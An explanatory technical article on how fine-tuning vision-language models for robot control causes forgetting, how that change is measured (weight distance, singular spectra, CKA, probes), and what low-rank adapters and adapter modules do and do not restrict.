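# Low-rank adapters, partial freezing and layer-wise unfreezing when vision-language models are fine-tuned for robot control

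## What can a vision-language model lose when it learns to control a robot?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Training on very large collections of web material enables it to name objects, read labels and answer questions about scenes that were not in the training data. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", into robot movements. Most developers build one by further training a finished VLM on recorded robot demonstrations. The term VLA dates from 2023 and Google's RT-2 model, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works (Kadam and Parsa, 2026).

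Researchers start from a VLM because robot data are scarce. The largest manipulation datasets hold roughly 100,000 to a million examples, far too few to cover the objects and phrasings that a robot will meet in a home. A VLM already covers many of them. But training it to control a robot changes the same weights that hold this knowledge, and can destroy it. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses older abilities as it learns a new task.

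### The parts of a VLA

The pretrained VLM inside a VLA is its backbone. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a widely used open model whose backbone, a VLM called Prismatic, has three distinct parts. A vision encoder of about 600 million parameters turns patches of the camera image into vectors. It joins the outputs of two pretrained networks, SigLIP, which is better at identifying objects, and DINOv2, which is better at locating them. A small two-layer network, the projector, maps these vectors into the input space of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which processes them together with the instruction.

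A language model outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but a robot arm needs numbers. For each of an action's seven dimensions, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins and gives each bin a token. Llama's tokenizer had only 100 spare slots, so OpenVLA overwrites the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary, which removes a small part of the original model before training starts. Training is then ordinary next-token prediction, with the loss computed only on the action tokens.

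Producing actions token by token is slow, and rounding costs precision. The main alternative is an action expert, a separate network that outputs continuous actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, added one with 300 million parameters to PaliGemma, an open VLM with 3 billion. The expert started from random weights. It predicts a chunk of 50 future actions by flow matching, which works as follows. Take a demonstrated chunk A and some random noise ε, and blend them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

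A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

The network sees this blend and the observation o (images, instruction, joint angles) and has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration. With the sign chosen so that generation runs from noise to action, the loss is

L = E ‖v(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

where v is the network's output. At run time the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the direction it predicts.

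The successor model, *π0.5*, uses both methods in turn. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) first trained it on discrete action tokens, mixing data from many embodiments (robot bodies) with web tasks such as captioning and question answering. They added an action expert only in a second stage.

### How the action loss reaches the backbone

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight, working backwards from the output, and moves each trainable weight a small step against its gradient. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. In OpenVLA, the gradient follows a single path from the action tokens back through all the layers of Llama, then the projector, then SigLIP and DINOv2.

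The path is less obvious in π0 because the backbone and the expert have separate weights. Image and instruction tokens pass through the backbone, while joint angles and noisy actions pass through the expert, and the two interact only in the self-attention layers. In those layers, each action token compares its query with the backbone's keys and takes in a weighted mixture of the backbone's values. A mask prevents image and text tokens from receiving information from the actions. Black and colleagues added it to keep the backbone's inputs close to its pretraining inputs.

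However, the mask governs only the forward pass. The expert reads keys and values computed with the backbone's weights, so the gradient of the action loss flows back into those weights and on into the vision encoder. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) identifies these attention links as the only route between the expert's weights and the backbone's.

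### Why older knowledge gives way

Neither loss contains a term for answering in words, so training can favor a weight change that lowers the action error slightly but ruins the model's captions. Robot demonstrations exercise only a few of the abilities that web data does, so training on them can damage the others. The scenes are mostly tabletops and kitchens, and the picture alone often determines what the robot should do next. Driess and colleagues point out that a policy for a long task, such as clearing a counter, can fit its demonstrations from the images and neglect the instruction. Training also repeats the same data many more times. A typical VLM run passes through its data once or twice, whereas OpenVLA's final run made 27 passes because performance on the real robot kept rising until accuracy on the training action tokens exceeded 95%.

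Adding a new action expert creates a second problem. Its weights start out random, and the gradient passes through them before reaching the backbone, so the first updates adjust pretrained weights to suit an untrained network. Driess and colleagues suspect that this interference causes π0's poor language following. In one of their trials, the robot was told to put a spoon in the bin but picked up a piece of trash. One of their comparisons supports this explanation. A variant that generates continuous actions with the backbone's own weights, adding only new projections for the actions, followed instructions better than π0 did. However, the evidence is behavioural, and when they also trained on VLM data, a model with an action expert followed language well even with the expert's gradient flowing freely into the backbone.

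Forgetting can also occur without a new expert. OpenVLA has none, but *Actions as Language* (2025) found catastrophic forgetting when it compared OpenVLA with the original Prismatic on visual question answering (VQA), which tests how well a model answers questions about images. It found the same in ECoT, a related policy that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Narrow training data and a loss that counts only actions appear to be enough to cause forgetting.

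### One measurement: Qwen before and after robot training

Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) report the starkest figures in *TwinBrainVLA*. They ran the experiment to motivate an architecture that keeps a frozen copy of the VLM beside the trained one. They trained two open VLMs from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, once on robot trajectories alone and once on robot trajectories mixed 1:1 with general question-and-answer data about images. During training, they tested general visual understanding on four benchmarks (POPE, SEED-Bench, ScienceQA and MME).

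With robot data alone, general visual understanding collapsed. Qwen3-VL's score on POPE fell from 88.87% to 0.04%.

The POPE score of 0.04% shows that the model's answers have collapsed, but not that the model can no longer recognize objects. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a set of yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *Nullu* (2024) explains that half the questions concern objects that are present and half concern objects that are absent, so random guessing would get about 50% right. If the 0.04% is an accuracy, it would mean that the model had almost stopped producing anything that a grader could read as yes or no. POPE results are also reported as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on the "yes" answers. A model that says "no" to everything has an F1 score of zero, so if the 0.04% is an F1 score, the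 model may simply have been answering "no" to almost every question.

Yu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that action training overwrites the semantic features VQA needs. They may be right, but the test measures changes in the model's outputs, not in its internal activations. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a standard Qwen3-VL robot policy could no longer hold a coherent conversation even when the prompt contained no image, so at least part of the damage affects its ability to produce language at all. The same paper cites the developers of an earlier model, ChatVLA, who attribute the loss to "spurious forgetting", in which robot training breaks the alignment between visual and textual representations, and to interference between the two tasks.

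Yu and colleagues report that the Qwen models declined steeply even with the 1:1 mixture, and conclude that such co-training only eases the symptoms. That conclusion is too strong for co-training in general. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a policy that was trained on vision-language and robot data together and scored only slightly below its original VLM on most general benchmarks, while training on robot trajectories alone again led to severe forgetting. In *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), VQA accuracy dropped early in a co-trained run and then partly recovered. By the end, the score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, had fallen from 58.6% to 53.1%, and the score on ERQA, which tests reasoning about robot scenes, from 47.3% to 41.0%. The score on a test of two-dimensional spatial understanding fell by only 0.6 points.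 However, *Actions as Language* reports low VQA scores for π0.5, whose training included web data. Co-training can preserve most of a VLM's abilities, but including vision-language data in the mixture does not guarantee it.

### What the robot tests measure

A VLA that fails at visual question answering may still control a robot competently. Yu and colleagues' ordinary single-backbone policy, built from Qwen3-VL-4B, succeeded in 55.2% of trials on a simulated benchmark, close to the 57.1% they list for π0.5. The damage is more likely to show when test conditions differ from the training data.

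Test conditions are in-distribution when they match the training data, and out-of-distribution when they differ from it in objects, scenes or wording. A small experiment by Yu and colleagues on a real Franka arm shows how much performance can differ between the two. In the demonstrations, the arm put red, green or blue blocks into a box. The ordinary policy succeeded in 22 of 30 trials with those blocks in new positions, but in only 9 of 30 with a yellow block. It never succeeded when told to put all the blocks in the box. Forgetting may not be the only cause, since a policy can also fail on a yellow block because its new motor skills are tied too closely to the old colours.

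Three simulated benchmarks recur throughout this literature:

- LIBERO, from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, has 130 tasks in four suites, with 50 human demonstrations for each task. Its designers meant it for studying robots that learn tasks in sequence, but VLA developers mostly use it in-distribution, where scores now reach 97% or more. Those scores are fragile: Kadam and Parsa cite a test in which OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero after the testers moved objects slightly.
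- SimplerEnv, from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tests policies that trained on real robot data in simulated copies of two real set-ups, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. Its results correlate strongly with real ones. Yu and colleagues count it as out-of-distribution because the simulated scenes are absent from the training data, though the robots and the kinds of task are familiar.
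- *CALVIN* (2021) tests chains of instructions, such as opening a drawer and then pushing a block into it. In the usual protocol, which *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes, a policy attempts 1,000 chains of five tasks, and its score is the average number completed, from 0 to 5.

### The range of options

Any measure that limits how far action training can change the backbone is a form of insulation. Fixing the whole backbone and training only the new parts would be the simplest, but Driess and colleagues found that the resulting policies performed very poorly. That leaves a range of choices, running roughly from the loosest to the tightest:

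- Full fine-tuning lets every weight change.
- A penalty on distance from the old weights also leaves every weight trainable, but adds a cost that grows as the weights move away from their pretrained values.
- Layer-wise learning rates let some layers change faster than others.
- Staged unfreezing starts with most layers fixed and releases them in groups as training proceeds.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fixes the old weight matrices and trains a small product of two thin matrices to add to each.
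- Adapter modules are small trainable networks that developers insert between or beside frozen layers.
- Partial freezing fixes chosen components or layers outright, as in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, which unfroze only the top four layers of its VLM.
- A stop-gradient passes the backbone's activations forward to the action expert but blocks the expert's training signal on the way back, so that the backbone learns only from other losses, if there are any.

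Co-training works on the data instead, and developers can combine it with any of these.

### Why the internals matter

The choice of fine-tuning method also matters to people who study the inside of a model, because robot training can make tools fitted on the original VLM unreliable. Much of their work relies on probes, small classifiers that read a property (say, whether there is a cup in the picture) from the model's activations. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation vector and w and b are numbers fitted on the original VLM. If the same picture produces h + Δ after robot training, the old probe's output changes by w·Δ. A small Δ along w can therefore reverse the probe's answer, even though a much larger Δ at right angles to w would not change it. The same applies to any feature direction found in the original VLM that researchers want to detect or intervene on in the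 robot policy.

When a probe fitted before fine-tuning fails on the new policy, the information may be gone, or it may have moved to another direction in the activations. Fitting a new probe to the policy's activations can help distinguish the two cases. A POPE score of 0.04% can't distinguish them, because POPE measures only the model's answers.

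## How is the change inside the model measured?

Researchers measure the effects of robot training in four ways: by the size of the weight change, its structure, the resulting activations, and the model's behaviour. A result from one measure often does not carry over to another. For example, a layer whose weights stay fixed can still produce different activations, and a small change in activations can lead to very different actions.

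### Distance between old and new weights

If W₀ is a layer's weight matrix before robot training and W₁ is the same matrix afterwards, the change is ΔW = W₁ − W₀. The usual measure of its size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Some layers have larger weights than others, so comparisons between layers need the relative distance:

‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W₀‖_F

A value of 0.02 means the change is 2% of the size of the original matrix. The calculation needs two saved checkpoints and no data.

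A large distance between the weights before and after training need not change the model's output at all. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) explains why. If a layer passes activations X to the next layer's weights W, multiplying X by any invertible matrix A and W by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, since XA·A⁻¹W = XW. In the simplest case, training doubles one weight matrix and halves the next, with nothing nonlinear between them. The relative distances are then 1 and 0.5, which are large, but the model behaves exactly as before.

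A small distance between the original and fine-tuned weights can also have a large effect on the output. For an input x, the layer's output changes by ΔWx, so the effect depends on how far x lies along the directions in which ΔW acts. The same ΔW might barely change the output for a photo of a street but change it a great deal for a photo of a kitchen table.

A layer's distance also doesn't reflect changes in earlier layers. If a developer trains layer 9 and freezes layer 10, layer 10's distance is zero, but its activations still change because its inputs do. Freezing a layer fixes its representations only if everything before it is also frozen.

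### The spectrum of the weight change

Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by σ and adds the result to the output along u. The singular values σ, ordered from largest to smallest, form the spectrum. Their squares add up to ‖ΔW‖_F², so the spectrum shows how the distance divides among directions. For example, a Frobenius norm of 10 can come from one direction with a singular value of 10 or from a hundred directions with singular values of 1 each.

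Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning*, summarize a spectrum by its cumulative energy, the share of the squared singular values that falls in the top k directions:

E(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_r²)

Here r is the rank of the matrix. An approximation that keeps only the top k pieces has a relative error of √(1 − E(k)), because the squared error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other matrix of rank k comes closer in Frobenius norm.

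Take a change with singular values 6, 3, 2 and 1. The squares are 36, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 50.

| Directions kept (k) | Cumulative energy E(k) | Relative error √(1 − E(k)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 |

An approximation that keeps 90% of the energy still has an error of about 0.3, and reducing the error to 0.1 requires keeping 99%.

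Kim and colleagues use the 99% threshold to compare training on robots that were already in π0's training data with training on robots that were new to it. They define it for both weight matrices and updates, but their discussion also refers to gradients. These can have quite different spectra. For example, a gradient from one training step may act in a few directions, while the total change after thousands of steps acts in many.

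A direction's share of the energy is also an unreliable measure of its importance. A direction with 1% of the energy may be needed to close the gripper at the right moment. If few inputs lie along a direction, it may hardly matter even with 50% of the energy. Energy therefore doesn't determine the rank at which a robot policy trains successfully, which has to be found by training at several ranks.

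### Similarity of activations

Measuring representational drift requires running both versions of the model on the same inputs. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, did this for π0.5 and OpenVLA. At every layer, each input produces one vector per token, so they averaged these vectors in three ways: over the image tokens, over the text tokens, and over both together. Each checkpoint then has, for each layer and each kind of average, a matrix with one row per input. After subtracting the mean of each column from matrices X (one checkpoint) and Y (the other), they computed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

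CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA for comparing neural networks, show that the formula compares two tables of similarities. XXᵀ contains the similarity between every pair of inputs in one model, and YYᵀ contains the same for the other. The numerator is the dot product of the two tables, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA is therefore high when inputs that were alike before training are still alike afterwards.

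Rotating all the activations does not change CKA, because it preserves the similarities between inputs. Multiplying all the activations by the same number does not change it either, because the factor cancels. Stretching some directions more than others lowers the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this, because a measure that stays the same under every invertible linear map gives the same result for any representation with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Language models often have thousands of dimensions.

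A probe from the original VLM can therefore fail completely after a rotation that leaves CKA at 1.

Averaging can hide drift as well. Shi and colleagues report the mean CKA over all layers, but in an 18-layer model, 17 unchanged layers and one with a CKA of 0.1 give a mean of 0.95. They measured drift on LIBERO, so their scores describe robot scenes and don't show what happened to the model's representation of ordinary web images.

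An experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) suggests that averaging over tokens is riskier still. It replaced activations in π0.5 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features. Average success on LIBERO was 89.9% without any replacement and 81.3% when the autoencoder processed each of the action expert's tokens separately. When it processed the average over tokens instead, success fell to 3.3%, although the reconstructions explained more than 95% of the variance. In the backbone, averaging left no successes at layers 0 to 12 on one LIBERO suite, but 60–85% at layers 14 to 17. A CKA score computed from averaged tokens could miss changes in the detail that averaging removes.

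### How far can CKA be trusted?

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that CKA can fall sharply when nothing useful has changed. They proved that moving a subset of the points far enough in one direction can lower the score, even if that subset is a single point among tens of thousands. In a small image classifier, they then shifted the activations for one class of images in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA fell towards zero, but the same linear classifier could still sort both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy.

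Researchers could set the CKA scores between a classifier's layers almost arbitrarily by training it further to match a chosen pattern while keeping its outputs. One such pattern formed a Christmas tree when charted. Making the first and last layers score as highly similar lowered accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.4%.

Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA, since some of these shifts may be rare in practice. They urge the most caution when nobody knows or controls how the models were trained. A developer who compares a VLM with a robot policy built from it knows how they were trained, but robot training could still plausibly shift the representations of one group of inputs in the same direction, such as all scenes that contain a gripper. This kind of shift lowers CKA without necessarily destroying information.

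CKA can also stay high through a change that matters, because the score depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Davari and colleagues cite a finding from *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) that removing low-variance directions barely affects CKA even when probes lose significant accuracy. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found a similar mismatch in the robot policy GR00T N1.7. They reversed direction words in its instructions, for example changing "left" to "right", and compared the activations in its action module. CKA changed comparatively little, but these edits had some of the largest estimated effects on the predicted actions. The mismatch was not clear in π0.5. They compared two instructions given to one model, but a small shift caused by training could have an equally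 large effect.

Another problem with CKA is that unrelated activations do not score zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the chance level rises with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For noise that is equally strong in all d dimensions, the expected score on n inputs is about d/(n + d), so two unrelated models with 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, which lowers the chance level, sometimes to almost zero. Grant and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of π0.5's action expert, and 0.02 after shuffling the rows so that the inputs no longer matched.

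Gröger and colleagues turn this shuffling into a correction. They shuffle many times, take a high percentile τ of the scores, and compute

calibrated score = max((CKA − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

When τ is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25. The results agree closely with those from an existing bias correction for CKA (*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024).

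Gröger and colleagues applied their correction to the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. The correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they concluded that most of the apparent convergence was an artefact. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. Gröger and colleagues had used the highest score over all pairs of layers, as earlier work did, and the paper shows that calibrating this maximum can itself remove the trend. At fixed layers, halfway through the model or at its end, the trend stayed positive after calibration.

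This dispute has little bearing on drift scores, which compare each layer with the same layer in another checkpoint without searching for the best match. The chance level still matters, and estimating it with a shuffled control at each layer takes little compute. Davari and colleagues also recommend using more than one measure. One candidate is Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the gap that remains. It performed consistently well in the tests in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*.

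CKA takes more computation than the weight measurements because both models must process the inputs. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA gave stable values with about 10,000 images. For that many images, storing one averaged vector of 4,096 numbers per image at each of 32 layers takes roughly 5 gigabytes per model, at 4 bytes per number. The version of CKA in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) processes the inputs in small batches, which avoids holding all the vectors in memory at once.

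### What the model can still do

VQA scores and robot trials measure functional change, but the results depend heavily on the choice of robot task. Grant and colleagues gave an empty instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions. Its success rate fell only from 99.2% to 96.0% on LIBERO-Object, but from 98.8% to 12.0% on LIBERO-Goal, where different tasks share the same scene. A policy that had lost all understanding of language could therefore still do very well on LIBERO-Object.

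Tasks altered to fall outside the training distribution are more revealing. Grant and colleagues report that slightly moving the objects reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero and that of π0.5 to at most 38%. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robustness analysis of VLAs, also compares variants of the same policy, including OpenVLA-OFT with and without its wrist camera, which helps separate the effects of design choices.

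Robot trials are slow, and a small number of them leaves a wide margin of error. *VLA-Trace* used 200 trials per LIBERO suite in its main tests. At a success rate near 50%, that gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 percentage points.

A failure alone also does not show what caused it. Grant and colleagues could still read the relevant scene information from the activations with over 99% accuracy, so they attribute the failure to the later steps that turn this information into actions. They note that another team saw a fine-tuned π0.5 fail in the same way on a real robot and blamed drift in the vision encoder.

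### Lost answers and lost knowledge

To answer a VQA question correctly, a model has to represent what is in the picture, connect it to the question, and give the highest probability to a suitable word. Robot training can break the last step without affecting the first two. A policy like OpenVLA, whose loss is computed only on action tokens, may learn to produce them after any prompt. In a policy with an action expert that trains only on robot data, the backbone's final activations can drift away from those that its output layer turns into language. Either change could explain the Qwen model's 0.04% on POPE even if its internal representation of a chair were intact, but a real loss of visual knowledge could also explain it.

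A researcher could tell these apart by running POPE's images and questions through both the original VLM and the robot policy, then training a new linear probe on each model's activations to predict whether the named object is present. The probes must be compared on images and objects they were not trained on. If the two probes do equally well, the information has survived and the fault lies in how the policy produces answers. If the policy's probe does much worse, the information is gone or a linear probe can no longer read it.

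A probe on the vision encoder's output may succeed even if the information never reaches the part of the model that answers, and it is almost certain to succeed if the developer froze the encoder. A second probe in the late layers of the language model, at the position where the answer should begin, would show whether the information gets that far.

A quicker check compares only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, however unlikely both have become. If "yes" becomes more likely relative to "no" when the object is present, the model still encodes the object's presence, even though it no longer outputs the answer. If the relative probability does not rise, the result is ambiguous, because the output layer may no longer match the activations that feed it.

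A successful probe shows only that information is present. Researchers can test whether the policy uses it by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the actions change, as Grant and colleagues do with their action probes.

| Measurement | What it shows | What it can miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | How far each weight matrix has moved | Whether the output changed; drift that comes from earlier layers | Two checkpoints; no data |
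| Spectrum of the weight change | How many directions account for the change | Whether inputs lie along those directions; weak directions that matter | One decomposition per matrix; no data |
| CKA | Whether inputs that were alike are still alike | Rotations that break old probes; low-variance changes; detail lost in averaging. Outliers can also lower it without functional loss | Thousands of inputs through both models, plus a shuffled control |
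| Behaviour (VQA, probes, altered robot tasks) | What the model answers or does, and what a probe can still read | The cause of a failure; VQA confuses lost answers with lost knowledge, and probes do not show use | Graded questions, labelled images and hundreds of robot trials |

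## What does a low-rank adapter restrict, and what does it leave free?

Developers adopted LoRA mainly to save memory. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) used it to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA also has a reputation for protecting old knowledge, because the pretrained weights stay frozen. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists knowledge retention among LoRA's advantages for this reason.

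The fine-tuned model computes with the sum of the old weights and the adapter, so how much it forgets depends on that sum. Subtracting the adapter recovers the old weights exactly, but this doesn't prevent forgetting while the adapter is in use.

### The algebra

Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

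h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

A reduces x to r numbers, and B expands them into a correction to the output. The developer chooses the constant α, which scales the correction. Hu and colleagues note that with Adam, a standard optimizer, tuning α has roughly the same effect as tuning the learning rate.

A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one until the first training step.

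### How the action loss reaches A and B

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output h. In full fine-tuning, the weight matrix would receive the gradient G = gxᵀ, summed over all the tokens in a batch. By the chain rule, LoRA's matrices receive

∂L/∂B = (α/r)GAᵀ

∂L/∂A = (α/r)BᵀG

Both contain G, so the same error signal trains the adapter as would train the full matrix. On the first step B is zero, which makes the gradient of A zero, and only B moves. With plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the first change to the layer's effective weights is

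ΔW = −η(α/r)²GAᵀA

Full fine-tuning would have changed the weights by −ηG on the first step. The adapter's update has an extra factor, AᵀA, which discards everything in G except the part that acts on r random input directions. From the second step onwards A changes too, so training can turn those directions towards ones that reduce the loss.

The signal also continues to earlier layers:

∂L/∂x = (W₀ + (α/r)BA)ᵀg

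Gradients still pass through W₀ when it is frozen, so the action loss can train an adapter in the vision encoder even when dozens of frozen matrices lie between them. In a policy like π0, the action expert's gradient also reaches any adapters on the backbone's key and value matrices, unless a stop-gradient blocks it.

### Rank has a ceiling, but size and direction do not

A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, LoRA instead trains 32 × (4096 + 4096) = 262,144 parameters, or 1.6% as many. At rank 2,048, A and B together have as many parameters as the full matrix.

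A rank-32 adapter leaves a layer's output unchanged when Ax = 0, and the inputs that satisfy this form a subspace with at least 4,064 of the 4,096 dimensions. Any change it does make to the output must lie in the space spanned by the 32 columns of B. But real activations almost always have some component along the rows of A, so the adapter affects nearly every input to some degree. The rank limit also applies to each matrix separately. Because many layers carry adapters, with nonlinear steps between them, the activations in a late layer can drift in far more than 32 directions.

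Nothing in the formula limits the size of the update, because the entries of A and B can grow freely. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, show how much this matters. They took trained adapters and multiplied each one by a strength factor, leaving its rank and directions as they were. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a higher score means worse predictions. These are the results for a rank-256 adapter that they had trained on mathematics for Llama-3.1-8B:

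| Strength of the adapter | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 1 (as trained) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 15,562 |

The same adapter is nearly harmless at half its trained strength but makes the model unusable at four times its trained strength. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, predicted this kind of behaviour from a simplified mathematical model of attention. Their analysis suggests that forgetting sets in abruptly as the norm of the update grows, and likewise as the network gets deeper.

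The chosen rank, r, is also only an upper limit on how many directions an adapter can use, whatever the training method, and a poor guide to how many it ends up using. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 73.1% at rank 64 but 4.7% at rank 128, and the failed high-rank adapters had concentrated their updates in relatively few directions. The collapse may be specific to their training schedule, since they cite another team that saw none in a different set-up, and it may not carry over to robot policies, which mostly learn by imitation.

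### A small update that reverses a direction

A worked example shows how little a low rank and a small norm guarantee. Let W₀ be the 4096-dimensional identity matrix, which passes every input through unchanged, and let u be a vector of length 1. Add the update

ΔW = −2uuᵀ

It has rank one, so the smallest possible LoRA adapter can produce it, with A = uᵀ, B = −2u and α/r = 1. Its Frobenius norm is 2, while that of the identity is √4096 = 64, so the relative distance is about 3%. Yet an input that lies along u comes out reversed:

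(I − 2uuᵀ)u = u − 2u = −u

Inputs perpendicular to u do not change. A probe that tests the sign of the activation's component along u is now always wrong, and a later layer that uses this component receives it with the opposite sign.

CKA does not detect any of this. The matrix I − 2uuᵀ is a reflection, which, like a rotation, preserves the similarities between inputs, so the CKA score between the layer's old and new outputs is exactly 1. The new matrix's singular values are also all still 1.

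Such an update would have little effect on most inputs, because a random input has on average only 1/4096 of its squared length along u. Ordinary training also doesn't particularly favor an exact reflection. The harm depends on whether the model needs the information carried along u.

One fine-tuning method does train reflections. Yuan, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation*, multiply each frozen matrix by a chain of learned ones. A single reflection gives

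W₀(I − 2uuᵀ) = W₀ − 2(W₀u)uᵀ

which is the old matrix plus an update of rank one, so a chain of r reflections gives an update of rank at most r. The method preserves the singular values of W₀ by construction. If that protected knowledge, it should forget less than LoRA.

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, found no consistent advantage of this kind. They compared six methods, tuning the learning rate separately for each and repeating the runs with three random seeds. Training Llama-3.1-8B on programming raised its loss on general text by 0.011 with LoRA, 0.015 with the reflection method and 0.025 with OFT, which, like the reflection method, approximately preserves singular values.

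### Adapter modules

Adapter modules are older than LoRA. Each has a narrow middle, or bottleneck, and changes the output h of the frozen layer before it to

h′ = h + U f(Dh)

D reduces h to m numbers, f is a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to full width. Hu and colleagues describe an original design with two such modules in each transformer block and a later one with a single module.

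The bottleneck width m works much like LoRA's rank. Each module's correction lies within at most m directions but can be any size. Gradients from the action loss also pass through the frozen layers to train these modules.

An adapter module differs from LoRA mainly in its nonlinear function, which means it has no equivalent ΔW to add to the old weights. The spectrum of the weight change therefore does not describe it, and the relative distance of every original matrix is zero even if the policy's behaviour has changed completely. LoRA also approaches full fine-tuning as its rank grows, whereas a very wide adapter module is still an extra network layer.

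Adapter modules also slow the model, because each runs only after the layer before it has finished. Hu and colleagues found that one forward pass of a medium-sized GPT-2 on a short text took 19.8 milliseconds without adapter modules and 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the design. The delay was only 2–3% when the model processed 32 longer texts at once, but a robot usually handles one observation at a time. LoRA avoids the delay because a developer can add (α/r)BA to W₀ once, before deployment.

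### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) established the usual view in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics, using both question-and-answer pairs and up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They measured forgetting by averaging the model's scores on three tests of common sense and school science.

After training on 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 0.545 on those tests of retained ability and rank-256 LoRA scored 0.617. But full fine-tuning learned more, solving 26.3% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 22.4% for LoRA. When the training data was programming questions and answers, rank-256 LoRA matched full fine-tuning at programming and still forgot less. After 16 passes through the mathematics question-and-answer data, the retained-ability scores were nearly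 equal, at 0.567 for rank-256 LoRA and 0.559 for full fine-tuning. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less.

LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when it learns the new task equally well, so learning less doesn't fully explain the difference. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found this with RoBERTa, a small language model, on six text-classification tasks where both methods reached equivalent accuracy. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, although the difference didn't show up in accuracy on the new task.

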